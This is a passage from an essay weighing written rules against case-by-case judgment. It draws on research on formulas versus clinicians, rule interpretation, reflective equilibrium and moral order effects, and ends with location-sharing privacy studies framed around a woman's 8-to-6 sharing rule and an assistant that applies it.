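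The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 comparisons. The average correlation with the diagnoses was .28 for the psychologists and .31 for the formulas. To check that this advantage didn't come from fitting and scoring the formulas on the same patients, Goldberg also built them on some patients and tested them on the rest. Formulas built on half the patients still did better than the psychologists in 86% of comparisons, and those built on a tenth did better in 72%.

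It may seem impossible for an imitation to be better than the original. The reason is that a psychologist's ratings mix several ingredients. One is a steady weighted sum of the scores, which the formula captures. Another is any valid pattern that a weighted sum can't express, as when one score matters only if another is high. The last is random error from boredom, tiredness or distraction. The formula drops both the patterns and the error, so it wins if the error was doing more harm than the patterns were doing good. An equation for a judge's accuracy shows the balance:

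psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (.46), and *G* is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that sum (.68). *R*ₛ is how well the formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings (.77). *C* is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses that the best sum leaves unexplained and the part of the ratings that the formula leaves unexplained (.08). The formula's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. The psychologist's accuracy is .77 of that, or .24, plus about .05 from the second term. The total is within rounding of the .28 that Goldberg reports.

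Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than a formula fitted to it, at .33. This supports the explanation, because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error. The formula had little left to remove, and it still lost the patterns. The individual psychologists also clearly outperformed their formulas in one of the seven groups of patients, with an average correlation of .20 against .13.

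Goldberg's result supports a rule computed from the woman's decisions. It gives less support to a rule she wrote on a Sunday, since people misjudge the weights they use. But Robyn Dawes found that the weights matter surprisingly little. His *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) reported that even weighted sums with random weights did better than real judges, provided that each factor counted in the right direction. His *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) discusses the simplest version, in which every factor has the same weight. One of his examples is the use of equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police, a choice that officers and civil-liberties groups had disagreed about.

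The invented ratings from the discussion of policy capturing show how much this helps the woman. In those ratings, working hours counted +1, a coming meeting +3 and a private place −5. If the three features vary independently and each is present in half the requests, we can calculate how well other sets of weights would predict her ratings.

| Weights for hours, meeting, private place | Correlation with her captured weights |
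|---|---|
| Equal weights (+1, +1, −1) | .88 |
| The weights she stated (+60, +20, −20) | .56 |
| Her written rule (hours only) | .17 |

Equal weights do well even though nobody thought about them, and they do better than her own stated priorities. Dawes's finding therefore supports rules written by people who can name the right factors but can't say how much each one matters. Her 8-to-6 rule leaves out two of the three factors, so no result about weights can justify it.

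Simple formulas also do well outside psychological diagnosis. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout describe a formula that uses the age of a Bordeaux vintage and the weather of its region. It accounts for 83% of the variation in the auction prices of mature wines, and it predicted those prices better than expert tasters did. Judgments about wine can be checked against auction prices, and judgments about Goldberg's patients could be checked against their diagnoses, but nothing outside the woman settles whether a colleague should have seen her location. A rule can at most come closer to her usual answer than she does on a given day.

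Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein generalised the point in their book *Noise* (2021), which separates *bias*, the average error, from *noise*, the scatter of judgments that ought to be the same. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. A formula that is always 4 too high therefore has a lower mean squared error (16) than a person whose estimates are right on average but scatter with a standard deviation of 5 (25).

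The best-known example in *Noise* is an insurance company where two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by about 55%, though executives had expected about 10%. Differences between people don't arise when one person sets a rule for herself, but her judgments are still subject to what the book calls occasion noise, the variation within one person that Keswani and colleagues measured with repeated kidney choices.

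### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the long argument over clinicians and formulas, also supplied the main objection to relying on formulas. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should abandon the 90% estimate because the formula left out a fact that decides the matter. The hospital scan is likewise a decisive fact that the 8-to-6 rule leaves out.

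The psychologists in Goldberg's study saw only the test profiles, and the formulas used the same scores. The study therefore could not include broken-leg cases, in which a person departs from the formula because of a fact it lacks. The woman, however, could respond to such facts. If we describe each request by three features, part of what looks like noise in her decisions may be her response to a fourth.

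Meehl accepted that people should override a formula for a broken leg, but he worried that they would see exceptions too often. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are real exceptions and that the rule gets all the others right. The woman recognises 18 of the 20, but she also mistakes 5% of the ordinary requests for exceptions. She corrects 18 mistakes and makes 49 new ones, so she ends with 51 errors where the rule alone would have made 20. To make fewer errors than the rule, she must misjudge fewer than 1.8% of ordinary requests. That is much easier when the evidence is a calendar entry for a hospital scan than when it is a feeling that a colleague is being nosy today.

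In several of the early studies comparing clinicians with formulas, the clinicians did no better than the formulas even though they had additional information. These studies did not directly test what happens when people can override a formula, however, because the clinicians judged from scratch and had no formula to correct.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have led to workers who stayed longer.

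De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found the opposite in 2020 among staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. A technical fault had caused a tool to show wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the details of the call, and used them. The two studies suggest that overrides work when the person has specific information about the case and must justify the departure, but the settings differ in too many ways to be sure that this is why. In both studies, people were overriding someone else's formula, and they may be more or less willing to break a rule they wrote themselves.

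### When wording and purpose diverge

The case for obeying the rule assumes that we know what the rule is. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart thought the words settle the clear cases, so an ordinary car may not enter. Fuller asked about a working Second World War truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought nobody could say whether the rule covers the truck, or even the car, without considering what the rule is for.

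Experimenters have since put such cases to ordinary people. In one study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who, after a dog ran around and barked, banned dogs to spare customers such disturbances. Of the volunteers, 97% said that someone who brought in another unruly dog broke the rule, 48% said the same of someone who brought in a guide dog, and 7% of someone who brought in a goldfish.

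A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, used four rules, among them "no vehicles in the park" and "no shoes in the house". When an act went against a rule's wording but not its purpose, such as wearing brand-new shoes indoors, participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling it a violation. When an act went against the purpose but not the wording, such as walking in with muddy bare feet, the chance was 22%. People seemed to give the wording more weight than the purpose.

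A further experiment with 364 people complicates this. Participants who had to judge both whether the person in the story broke the rule and whether that person was morally to blame again treated breaches of the wording as more serious violations than breaches of the purpose, with averages of 4.58 and 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who did not have to judge blame, the two averages were almost the same, 3.46 and 3.54. The researchers think that people who could express their moral verdict in the question about blame took "Did he break the rule?" to be about the words, while the others also considered the purpose when deciding what the rule was.

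How people read a rule also depends on what they want it to do. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* describes a study across several countries whose examples included a zero-tolerance law on drinking and driving. A driver who had used a mouthwash containing alcohol broke only the law's wording, while one who had taken ecstasy defeated only its purpose of preventing accidents. Both wording and purpose affected people's verdicts in every country, but people relied more on the wording when the researchers encouraged them to coordinate with others.

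An assistant that shares the woman's location at the hospital follows the wording of her instruction, but she could fairly complain that it broke the rule as she understood it. The case for following the wording is stronger when other people rely on it. If her team plans its day expecting everyone to be visible from 8 to 6, a colleague who cannot find her will want to know why, and the team can no longer use its schedule if the assistant hides her whenever it guesses she would prefer that.

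Participants in the restaurant study also had an advantage over the assistant, because they knew from the story why the owner had banned dogs. The woman's instruction gives days and hours but no reason. An assistant that wants to serve the instruction's purpose has to guess it, and "so that colleagues can find me for work" and "so that my team can see I am working" lead to different answers about a morning at the hospital.

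## The view that rules and cases should correct each other

After the Tuesday at the hospital, the woman with the 8-to-6 rule would want to change the rule. After turning on sharing that Friday evening, she would more likely keep the rule and regret the decision. On the third view, she should revise the rule or the decision, whichever she is less willing to stand by.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), although his subject was logic. He argued that, to be justified, a rule of inference has to fit the particular inferences we accept, and those inferences have to fit our rules. If a rule leads to an inference we refuse to accept, we amend the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we refuse to amend, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

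John Rawls had proposed a similar method for ethics in a 1951 paper. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called its end point *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's principles and judgments agree and she knows which principles her judgments rest on. He started only from *considered judgments*, which people make calmly and confidently, without standing to gain from the answer. The woman's Friday decision doesn't qualify because she made it under pressure. The condition about gain suits questions of justice better than questions of privacy, where the rule is meant to protect her own interests.

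### Two rounds of revision

Suppose a man believes that lying is always wrong. A friend asks what he is doing on Saturday, and because he is organising the friend's surprise party, he says he has to work. He is surer that this lie was all right than he is of his rule, so he changes the rule. He now believes that lying is wrong unless the other person will be glad of the lie on learning the truth.

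He then tests the new rule on another lie. Last winter he told his grandmother that he loved a scarf he never wears, and he thought of this as a harmless kindness. She would not be glad to learn the truth, so by the amended rule he did wrong. He could add another exception, but it would have to cover any lie that gets him out of an awkward moment, and he won't go that far. He also trusts his verdict less because it suited him, and because the lie led his grandmother to knit him two more scarves. He gives up the verdict and keeps the rule. His rule and his verdicts now agree, though a new case could change that.

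This took time, and the man was free to change both his rule and his judgments about cases. An assistant that receives a request at 11 on the Tuesday has no authority to rewrite the woman's rule, and she is busy having a scan. The third view is clearest about what she should do about the mismatch that evening, but when the request arrives, it gives the assistant less guidance than either of the other two.

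### Preferences that people build when asked

Goodman and Rawls wrote as if people already have rules and verdicts when they begin the procedure. But psychologists who study *constructed preference* think people often have no settled preference about a matter until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic, who had studied the stockbrokers, reviewed the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and in 2006 he and Lichtenstein edited a book of research papers with the same title.

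Some of the evidence comes from a 1971 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 (with a 1% chance of losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (with a 67% chance of losing $2). These two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later tried to explain the result away but reproduced it.

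Random error would have produced reversals in both directions, but these went overwhelmingly in one. The usual explanation is that people naming a price in dollars think first of the dollars they could win, while people making a choice think more about the odds.

Writing a rule and judging a request may differ in the same way. A settings page that offers days and hours leads the woman to think about those, while a request from a particular colleague leads her to think about him and what he will see. She may then have formed her 8-to-6 rule and her refusal at different times from different considerations. If so, the rule is neither a bad report of what she wanted nor a wise plan she later failed to keep. The agreement rate would then measure how often two ways of asking lead to the same answer, and there may be no prior preference that either answer could get right. People who grade the output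 of AI models show something similar when they change their criteria as they read more of it.

Some answers may still be better than others. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued that researchers who ask people to value things such as forests should work like architects, helping to build a defensible answer, rather than like archaeologists digging for one that is already there. On this view, the woman would have to work out what she wants when her rule and her judgment of a case don't match.

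### "Never" rules and their exceptions

If people build their values, they can do it badly. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) study *protected values*, things people say they would not give up for any benefit. The paper compares some absolute rules to the claim that all apples are red, which people may accept because no counterexample occurs to them.

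In their first experiment, 50 students heard about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and on average called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would make these actions acceptable, and they could do so in 53% of the cases where they had ruled an action out. Exceptions were easier to find for some actions than for others. Of the 90% of students who ruled out dumping a factory's trash in a river, 40% could think of an exception. Of the 28% who ruled out eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins, 79% could.

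A later web experiment with 63 people included a control. In two of its four groups, participants tried to think of counterexamples for half of the eight items, then answered all the original questions again. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had thought about, and went from 46% to 47% on the others. Participants gave up the absolute answer in 17 of the 33 cases where they found a counterexample, and in none of the 18 cases where they didn't. Seeing that one "never" was too strong did not lead people to question their others.

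The instructions may have pushed participants a little, since they said that many people who give absolute answers could perhaps imagine exceptions if they tried. Nobody asked participants to look for cases that would make them stricter. In another of the experiments, people became stricter without being asked about actions they had at first accepted, so the total share of absolute refusals fell only from 57% to 54%.

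People who say "never" also seem to be thinking of violations of a certain size. In one experiment, participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might wipe out a wild plant. Some said that such a risk was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or not even then. Yet they approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. They may have treated the tiny chance as zero. But in another experiment, the number of forests or dolphins at stake also affected people's answers, and it should not matter to someone with an absolute rule.

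People can adopt absolute rules deliberately, as Schelling recommended, and Baron and Leshner tested whether their participants had done so. One answer they offered was that real exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to allow the action. Participants chose this answer in only 9% of cases. In 28% they said the action was unacceptable as a general rule but that we should make exceptions if sure enough, and in 38% they said they could not imagine any acceptable case. So most of the "never" rules in these experiments were not strict rules adopted as a strategy. Someone who writes "never" in a standing instruction might be using it that way, since the result affects her.

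### One story against a principle

In these experiments, people had to think of their own counterexamples, but Horne, Powell and Hummel gave participants one in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). They tested the principle that in life-or-death situations you should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives, which people tend to endorse strongly. Online participants judged six short stories and then marked their agreement with the principle on a slider without numbers. For one group, the last story was about killing a patient to give his organs to five others, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

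Participants who had read it agreed less with the principle, by about 0.8 standard deviations. When participants rated the principle again about six hours later, the gap was about 0.6. Only 67 of the 195 came back, although those who dropped out had given similar ratings the first time.

A second experiment added people who saw the principle for the first time in the evening. The researchers reported the chance that a randomly picked reader of the control stories would rate the principle higher than a randomly picked reader of the transplant story. That chance would be 50% if the story made no difference. It was 82% right after the stories and 80% among the same people in the evening, but 67% among those first asked in the evening. So the story seems to have changed people's minds a little even when nobody asked them about the principle right after they read it, though the 67% figure is imprecise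 because each of the late groups had around 26 people.

An emotional jolt would probably have faded by evening, and the unrelated stories hid the study's purpose. But the experiment doesn't establish what people learned. Horne and colleagues concede that some may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing anyone. If so, they learned from the transplant story what they had agreed to, much as the woman learned from the hospital visit what her rule covered. Someone who writes rules would want to find this out in either case.

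The participants also did only half of what Goodman described. They lowered their ratings of the rule, but nobody asked them to write a better one, so we don't know what they would put in its place. Horne, Powell and another colleague had already found a similar drop with the footbridge story in 2013, so the effect has appeared in three experiments by overlapping teams. A replication by an independent group would be more informative than a fourth experiment by these researchers.

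### Opposite answers to one question

When a rule conflicts with a judgment about a case, people do not always favor the judgment about the case. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe asked students to imagine a universe in which everything, including every human decision, is completely caused by earlier events, so that each decision has to happen as it does. They asked one group whether a person in this universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They told another group about Bill, who lives in this universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully responsible.

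The answer to the general question works like a stated rule, and the answer about Bill works like a case judgment. No student answered both questions in this part of the study, but if the two groups were alike, at least 72 + 86 − 100 = 58% would have held both that nobody there can be fully responsible and that Bill is. With a shorter story, in which Bill stabs his family, 50% said that he could be responsible, which lowers the minimum to 36%.

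Nichols and Knobe then described the conflict to 19 people and asked which answer they would keep. Ten kept the general claim and nine kept the verdict on Bill. With so few people, the true share who would keep the general claim could be from about 30% to 75%. The result doesn't support the idea that people who notice such a conflict reliably resolve it the same way.

### Emotion, abstraction or distance

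Whether to revise the rule or the judgment about the case depends partly on why the two conflict. Nichols and Knobe favour emotion as the explanation. In another version of their study, 64% said that a serial rapist in the determined universe could be fully responsible, but only 23% said this of a man who cheats on his taxes. Both cases are concrete, so concreteness alone can't explain the difference. Nichols and Knobe also cite an earlier study in which people who had watched a video of a bully beating a teenager gave harsher verdicts in unrelated cases of negligence.

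Emotion might distort a judgment, or it might be part of judging well. Nichols and Knobe compare deciding whether a poem is moving. You decide by how the poem makes you feel, but if the poet is your best friend, your feelings about him will mislead you. The woman's discomfort at the thought of a colleague seeing her at the hospital is like the feeling about the poem, since it is how she knows what a burden the request would be. Her discomfort at refusing on the Friday is more like the feeling about the friend. Emotion influenced both decisions, so she can't use its presence alone to decide which one to revise.

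The evidence that emotion affects these judgments has weakened since 2007. Adam Feltz and Florian Cova pooled the available studies in 2014 and concluded that emotional reactions had little effect on people's judgments about free will and responsibility. Cova and colleagues had also found that patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion still held people in a deterministic universe responsible.

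Abstraction might affect people's judgments even if emotion plays no part. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suggested in 2010 that many people misunderstand the general question. They take "completely caused by the past" to mean that what a person wants or decides has no effect on what he does, so they conclude that nobody is responsible. In a story about Bill, he clearly killed his family because he wanted to. On this account, the verdict about Bill deserves more trust, because the people who gave the general answer were answering a different question. Similarly, Royzman and colleagues found that readers did not believe the siblings would come to no harm.

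Psychological distance seems the most obviously relevant explanation for rules written in advance. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *construal level theory*, people think of distant events in terms of a few central features and of near ones in detail. On the Sunday, people think of next month's requests as "colleagues in working hours", but when one arrives it involves a scanner and a particular colleague. The evidence on moral judgment is mixed. In 2014, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić ran four large replications of work on whether people judge distant acts more harshly. Distance in time made no consistent difference. Social distance had the effect originally reported, but getting people to think abstractly had the opposite effect. In 2011, Chris Weigel tested the theory on questions about free will and found that abstract thinking shifted people's answers, though not always in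 the same direction.

The conflict has held up better than any explanation of it. Before Nichols and Knobe, Nahmias and colleagues had found that 60 to 85% of people held wrongdoers responsible in three stories set in worlds where determinism is true. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues later found that most students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia said in general that determinism rules out responsibility. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, wrote that it was still unclear what drives people's conflicting attitudes, and later studies have ruled out fewer explanations than one would like.

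### The order of cases

Moral philosophers are supposed to be good at making principles and cases agree, so they are a natural group on which to test the method. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and others moral stories in different orders. In one pair of stories, a person could save others from a runaway boxcar by switching it towards one man or by pushing a man in front of it. People who read the pushing story first tended to condemn the push, and then condemned flipping the switch about as strongly. People who read the switch story first tended to approve of flipping the switch, and many of them still condemned the push. The order affected philosophers as much as it affected the others.

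At the end, the researchers asked whether using a person's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse, which would justify treating the push and the switch differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports how many endorsed the doctrine. In some versions of the test, the order of two other stories, about moral luck, also made people more or less likely to see a difference.

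| Group | Order that encouraged different verdicts | Order that encouraged equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, one pair of stories | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics specialists with a PhD, two pairs | 62% | 29% |

All the philosophers had read the same stories by the time they judged the doctrine. If the order of the stories swayed people in only one direction, about 42 in 100 philosophers would have accepted the doctrine after one order and rejected it after the other.

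The order of the stories made no difference to whether non-philosophers endorsed the principle. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect it with stories they had read much earlier. The philosophers did make the connection and chose a principle that fitted their verdicts, as someone seeking reflective equilibrium should. Because they were good at this, the arbitrary order of the stories affected their choice of principle as well as their verdicts.

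A particularist who commented on Schwitzgebel's post objected that finding a principle to fit one's judgments is the right way to do ethics, and that he had made it look like a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that the philosophers might still have arrived at the truth, but he worried that their principles depended on something they would not have accepted as a reason. His reply seems right to me, but it is a stronger objection to the philosophers' judgments than to the method of fitting principles to them.

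Reflection does not clearly remove bias from people's judgments. In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect of the cases' order. The effect was also no smaller among participants who said they already knew the trolley problem or had a stable opinion about it. Some philosophers had hoped that training would protect them from such biases. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses this idea, known as the expertise defence. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested a broader set of five biases and found that ethicists still showed some of them, though in some cases slightly less than laypeople.

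The order of cases could also affect the views of a whole field. The moral philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that his colleagues approve of turning the trolley in certain variants partly because of which cases the field happened to consider first. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the view they reach.

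### Where the revising stops

The order in which the man with the scarf considers his cases can change where he ends up. He might have thought of the scarf before the party, while he still believed that all lies were wrong. Feeling sure that the scarf lie was harmless, he might then have amended his rule to say that lying is wrong unless it does no harm. The party lie does no harm either, so he would have found no further conflict and no reason to reconsider the scarf. He would have started from the same rule and the same two verdicts, but gone on praising scarves. Both outcomes pass Goodman's test, since the man's rule and verdicts agree in each.

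Rawls accepted that different people might settle on different principles. He also distinguished a *narrow* equilibrium, in which a person only makes her own views consistent, from a *wide* one, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed the wide version. It would help the man, who would have to compare his two possible rules and ask whether a lie is wrong only because of the harm it does. He might still find more than one answer he can accept. That may not matter much for a location rule, since the woman could be content with either of two good rules. It matters more if someone else chooses which cases she sees first, because that person then influences which rule she ends up with.

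A deeper objection is that agreement among beliefs is worth little if the beliefs were bad to begin with. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a person can make a set of moral prejudices consistent without making any of them more credible. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Nisbett gave an example from reasoning about probability. Many people think that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely, and some would accept that as a general rule. Their rule and their inferences would then be in equilibrium, but both would be wrong.

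Brandt's objection is serious if moral judgments can get facts wrong, as guesses about roulette can. It is weaker for the woman's location, because she has no such facts to check her judgments against. But her starting judgments can still be poor by her own standards, for instance if she made them to avoid embarrassment. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked what would happen if philosophers learned about the order effect and could then reconsider. Schwitzgebel did not know, but thought this might weaken the effect, or strengthen it by making people keener to be consistent.

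## Whether a richer rule language closes the gap: location-sharing studies

If the woman could have added "while I am at the office" to her 8-to-6 rule, the app would have hidden her on the Tuesday, even though she didn't think about hospitals when she wrote the rule. Around 2010, many location apps let users list the people who could see them and some let them set hours, but few offered a condition like this. One explanation of the gap is therefore that people know what they want but the settings are too coarse to express it.

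Baum (2010), in *More Control More Sharing*, argued that apps such as Loopt and Google's Latitude were failing because they offered little more than lists of approved people. He had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he ran Zipano, a Carnegie Mellon spin-off that sold finer privacy controls. The other explanation is that people can't express what they want as rules, even with good tools. Patil, Le Gall and colleagues, in *My Privacy Policy*, let 103 people write whatever location rules they liked in everyday English, and most of the rules left out factors their writers rated as important.

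If Baum is right, people who get a richer language should write rules that match their judgments. If the second explanation is right, a computer given all of a person's verdicts should be able to find a good rule in the richer language, but the person's own rules should still fall short.

### PeopleFinder

In a study published online in 2008, Norman Sadeh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested people's own rules with PeopleFinder, an application for sharing location from a phone or laptop. In the laboratory, 19 people wrote rules about who could see their location and when. Each then judged 30 to 45 scenarios drawn from their own life, and could change the rules along the way.

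People's first rules satisfied them in 59% of cases. When the researchers scored each scenario under the rules in force at that point, the figure was 65%. Everyone's final rules, applied to all the scenarios, satisfied people in 70% of cases. That last figure overstates how well the rules work, because it includes the cases that had prompted the changes. Even so, revision removed only 11 of the 41 mismatches in every 100 cases.

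People who wrote more rules or spent more time did not do much better. This is weaker evidence against effort than it seems. Someone with simple preferences may need one rule and a minute, while someone with complicated ones may write eight rules and still miss a good deal. Effort could help both of them even if the second person did no better than the first.

Sadeh and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts without rules. Their nearest-neighbour method finds the requests a person has already judged that are most similar to a new one, and predicts the answer the person usually gave to those. Suppose the woman has approved requests from her manager at 10 on a Monday and at 2 on a Wednesday, and refused one at 9 on a Saturday evening. A request from him at 11 on a Thursday is more similar to the first two, so the method predicts that she will approve it.

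Using participants' own verdicts in this way gave the right answer in 82% of cases, 12 percentage points more than their final rules did. The verdicts evidently contained a pattern that participants had not managed to write down. Some of it may have been hard to express in PeopleFinder's rules, but a pattern in names and hours can usually be split into several rules. Patil and colleagues note that PeopleFinder's users were often dissatisfied with what their rules disclosed, even after revising them, but gave consistent feedback, which a method that learns from verdicts needs.

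The method would also have shown the woman at the hospital on the Tuesday, because the most similar requests in her record would be those from colleagues on other weekday mornings, nearly all of which she had approved. It can correct a mismatch that keeps recurring, such as a colleague she never wants to hear from at lunch. It does little for a case unlike any she has judged, unless the record includes the fact that makes the case different. She also can't read it through as she can a rule, or tell her team what it will do.

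PeopleFinder's rules did better in daily use than in the laboratory. Over 1,314 requests, the rules of the 12 most active users were right 79% of the time. There are several possible reasons for the difference. The application probably suited these users best, and they had more time to see what their rules did. Real requests also tend to come from the same few people in similar circumstances, while invented scenarios can cover situations that seldom arise. Someone looking back on a real disclosure usually knows that it did no harm. And if these users had become willing to say yes to almost everyone, a rule that allowed every request might have scored nearly as well.

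The last possibility is worth taking seriously because PeopleFinder's users tended to start with rules that were too strict and relax them later. People who mind a wrong disclosure more than a wrong refusal would sensibly start that way with an unfamiliar application. So some of the improvement over time may have come from growing trust in the application and its users rather than from learning to describe their preferences.

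### The best rule each language allows

Kelley and colleagues computed rules from their participants' verdicts, so their results show what each kind of setting can do regardless of the user's skill. They scored the rules on more than 7,500 hours of recorded locations, adding 1 for each hour correctly disclosed and subtracting *c* for each hour wrongly disclosed.

The penalty explains why coarse settings do badly. With a single opt-in switch, the penalty *c* works like Schauer's penalty for mistaken departures from a rule. If a person is comfortable sharing for a fraction *p* of the time, sharing is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 20, only people who are comfortable more than 95% of the time should opt in, and everyone else should share nothing. A finer setting applies the same test to smaller blocks of time, so a person who falls well short of 95% overall may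 pass it easily for time at the office.

The woman's 8-to-6 rule covers 150 hours over three weeks. Suppose she spends 120 of them at the office, where she is happy for colleagues to see her, and 30 elsewhere, where she is happy to be seen half the time. With *c* at 20, her rule scores 135 − 20 × 15 = −165, so she would do better sharing nothing. Adding "at the office" raises the score to 120, because she loses 15 hours of sharing that she wanted but avoids 15 that she didn't. With *c* at 5, the rule without a place scores 60, which is better than sharing nothing but worse than the rule with a place.

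The results for advertisers fit this reasoning. When *c* was 15 or more, rules that combined places with times led to nearly three times as much sharing as the opt-in switch. This gain was statistically significant at the 5% level if the rules also distinguished weekdays from weekends, but only at the 10% level otherwise. Using the same laboratory's data with *c* at 20, Baum estimated that richer settings led to two and a half times as much sharing with advertisers and more than twice as much with Facebook friends. In these studies, richer rules mainly reduce over-blocking, because someone who strongly dislikes mistakes can only refuse when the setting is coarse.

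Participants' ratings suggest that restricting sharing by place helps more than restricting it by time. Before the study, they rated how comfortable they would be if advertisers could see their location, on a scale where 7 was fully comfortable. The average was 2.6 if advertisers could always see it, 3.6 if only at times the participant chose, and 4.3 if only at places the participant chose. When judging actual visits, they were willing to share 47.5% of the time during weekday business hours and 35.8% at other times. They were willing to share 29% of the time at the place they visited most, probably home, and 55% at the second most visited. Hours may matter partly because they indicate where people are, and the woman's "8 to 6" probably meant roughly "at work".

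There are two reasons to discount the threefold gain. First, it appears at values of *c* that may be too high. The participants' ratings of the two kinds of mistake imply a ratio of between five and six, and at that ratio a person should opt in if she is comfortable about 85% of the time. More people would meet that threshold than the 95% one, so the advantage of finer settings is probably smaller. Second, computed rules always fit the verdicts they were computed from better than they will fit later ones, and a richer language makes this worse because it can fit more chance patterns. A rule for Thursday evenings at a certain café rests on three visits at most. If the person is really comfortable there 80% of the time, she will still say yes on all three visits about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the best computed rule will then include the café. In the following weeks that rule will be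 wrong one time in five, and at *c* = 20 the harm from those mistakes far outweighs the benefit of sharing correctly the rest of the time.

Richer settings had an advantage even without long lists of rules. With *c* at 100, a single rule that could combine place, time and kind of day led to almost three times as much sharing as the switch. Baum's slides present this as an answer to the worry that users won't make the effort. But a computer chose those rules after seeing every verdict.

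Two other studies also found complex preferences, so these 27 people, mostly students, were not unusual. Benisch, Kelley and colleagues (2009) tracked 30 people for a week and found that most had fairly complex preferences, which more expressive settings served better. Lin, Benisch and colleagues (2016) compared similar groups in the United States and China over three weeks and again found complex location-sharing preferences.

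### Rules in everyday language

Patil and colleagues had respondents write their own rules for a location-sharing service, as many as they wanted, instead of using a settings page. The respondents were aged 18 to 61 and came from several American cities, and 61% had at least a bachelor's degree. Before writing, they saw four sample rules about access to health records, a subject the researchers chose to avoid suggesting what a location rule should contain.

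The respondents wrote 321 statements, and the researchers judged 234 of them usable as rules for access to a location. Fifteen people wrote no usable rule. Of the 88 who did, 70 wrote three or fewer, including 32 who wrote only one. So people write about as many rules as Kelley's computed policies needed, which suggests that the problem is less the number of rules than their content.

After writing their rules, the respondents rated how important seven factors were in deciding whether to share their location, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The researchers compared these ratings with the number of rules, out of 234, that mentioned each factor.

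| Factor | Average rating | Rules that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the location | 4.79 | 175 |
| The reason for the request | 4.53 | 45 |
| Where the person is at the time | 4.28 | 12 |
| How precisely the location is shown | 4.18 | 12 |
| How often someone looks | 4.06 | 2 |
| The hour of the day | 3.62 | 9 |
| The day of the week | 3.36 | 2 |

Respondents gave the person's location at the time a rating of 4.28, but only one rule in twenty mentions it. The woman's rule lacked this factor on the Tuesday. Respondents could easily have expressed it in everyday English but usually left it out. They rated the hour and the day lowest, although location apps of the time did offer those as settings.

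The ratings may make the omissions look worse than they are. A list of factors makes it easy to call each one important, and all seven averaged above the middle of the scale. When respondents ranked the factors instead, the reason for the request fell from second place to fifth. The ratings also rely on people's own reports of what influences their judgments, which are often wrong. Since the study collected no verdicts on particular requests, it can't show how often people would have disliked the answers their own rules gave. Someone whose only rule is "my wife can always see where I am" may have left out six of the seven factors and still agree with that rule in every case.

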